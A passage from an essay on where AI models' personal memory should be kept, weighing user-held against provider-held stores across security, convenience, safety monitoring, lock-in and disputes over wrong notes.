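The authors think language models make success more likely this time, because people can state a preference in a sentence and any model can read it. That should help a good deal with the first problem but less with the second, since repeated rewriting distorted stored notes in the tests. The report's own sample record has a mistake of this kind. It lists a child's flu vaccination in October 2026, although the record was last updated in February and the report came out before October.

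The report also says the system should rely on rules it can enforce rather than on apps complying voluntarily. The system can control what an app receives, but not what the app does next. Alice's new app imports her results and adapts its lessons to them. If she later withdraws permission, the app gets no more updates but may still have its copy, and only a contract or the law can make it delete that copy.

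The report lists several obstacles, including missing standards for entries and permissions and a lack of tests that follow a memory over months or years. The legal and commercial obstacles are perhaps harder, it argues, because the companies best placed to build such a memory also gain most from keeping it to themselves. It calls for open standards first, then trials in areas such as education and health, and a legal foundation that includes something like attorney–client privilege for conversations with AI. It presents no working system or trial results, so it is best read as a design.

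### The case for leaving it with the provider

A large provider employs people to watch for intruders around the clock, which almost no household can do. But one successful attack on a provider could expose millions of people, far more than the theft of a family's laptop. For most people, an ordinary theft or a forgotten backup is probably more likely than such an attack. A hospital or a dissident has more reason to worry about a large central store that attracts many attackers.

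Memory held by the provider is also more convenient. It is available on both phone and laptop without the user having to maintain anything, and the history of pods suggests that few people will give that up for more control.

The provider can also adjust the model and the memory to work well together, whereas a small model on a phone may write worse notes. But separating the memory from the model makes faults easier to find. If the same notes produce a bad answer from one model and a good one from another, the fault is probably in the first model. Users can't easily run that comparison when one company keeps both the model and the memory to itself.

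Safety monitoring is a stronger reason for a provider to keep some data. People who hold their own memory can edit it, and someone planning an attack would presumably delete any notes that revealed the plan. A provider looking for dangerous patterns across conversations can't rely on a store the user controls. But it doesn't need the user's whole profile for this. It can keep a limited safety record for a short time and leave unrelated notes, such as those about food and family, elsewhere.

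### Lock-in and one-sided records

The main economic objection is that memory makes it harder for customers to leave. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) argues that as AI models become interchangeable, the big platforms are trying to protect their position by holding the context that makes AI useful. Each conversation or uploaded file improves the results, so the user has a little more to lose by leaving. Stanford HAI fears that schools and clinics could end up "renting access to their own users' context". Google acknowledges part of the problem in *Make the switch*, where Sanglaji writes that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting".

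DTI replied in a 2024 article that differences between models probably shape users' experience far more than personal data does, so someone who moves to a better model may not miss the old memory much. Providers also want each other's customers, which is why they build import tools. DTI reported in March that some people were already switching assistants over the companies' values, often in reaction to the news.

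For most individuals, the reply seems convincing. The average list of saved memories in Dash and colleagues' sample would fit on a page or two, and anyone could retype the important ones in an evening. An organisation has much more to lose. Its agents may depend on permissions, unfinished tasks and project memories built up by hundreds of staff. The import tools for chats and preferences don't transfer an agent's unfinished work or its logins.

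The import tools also depend on the old provider's cooperation. A company has less reason to work on its export tool than on its import tool, because it gains customers through imports and loses them through exports. DTI hopes companies will keep letting people download their raw data but says it can't be certain.

The remaining objection is that the provider controls the evidence when a user disputes a memory. It wrote the note, stores it, and holds the logs that could show where it came from. It may also be the company the user wants to sue. Courts routinely use records that banks and hospitals keep themselves, but a bank's customer gets regular statements and can compare them with receipts. A user who learns in October that an assistant has had a wrong note since January may have nothing from January to compare it with.

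A provider could keep the memory store and still fix much of this by sending the user or a custodian a dated copy of each change. That would create another sensitive file to protect, so it is more worthwhile for an agent that approves payments than for an assistant that remembers what someone likes for dinner.
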